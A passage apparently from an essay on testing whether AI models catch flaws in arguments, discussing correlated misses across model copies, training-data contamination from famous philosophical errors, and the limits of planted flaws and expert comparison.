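The same test can show how often copies of a model miss the same flaws. If five copies each miss 40 percent of the flaws independently, only about one flaw in 100 should get past all five. If 25 in 100 get past all five, the copies' shared weaknesses matter more than the number of copies. Researchers could then test whether people, or models from other companies, catch any of those 25.

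Famous mistakes would make poor test questions, because a model has probably read about Gettier's counterexamples and the refutation of Popper's definition of closeness to truth. A fairer test would ask a model trained only on texts from before 1974 what is wrong with Popper's definition.

Planted flaws are also limited to those that somebody already knows how to make. Nobody in the 1780s would have thought of planting the assumption that space is Euclidean, because nobody saw it as a flaw. A researcher can't plant a false premise about free will or the value of equality without first knowing which premises about those subjects are false. For premises like these, the best available substitute is to compare models with experts, as LMCA does, but a model that matches the experts perfectly will also match their mistakes.
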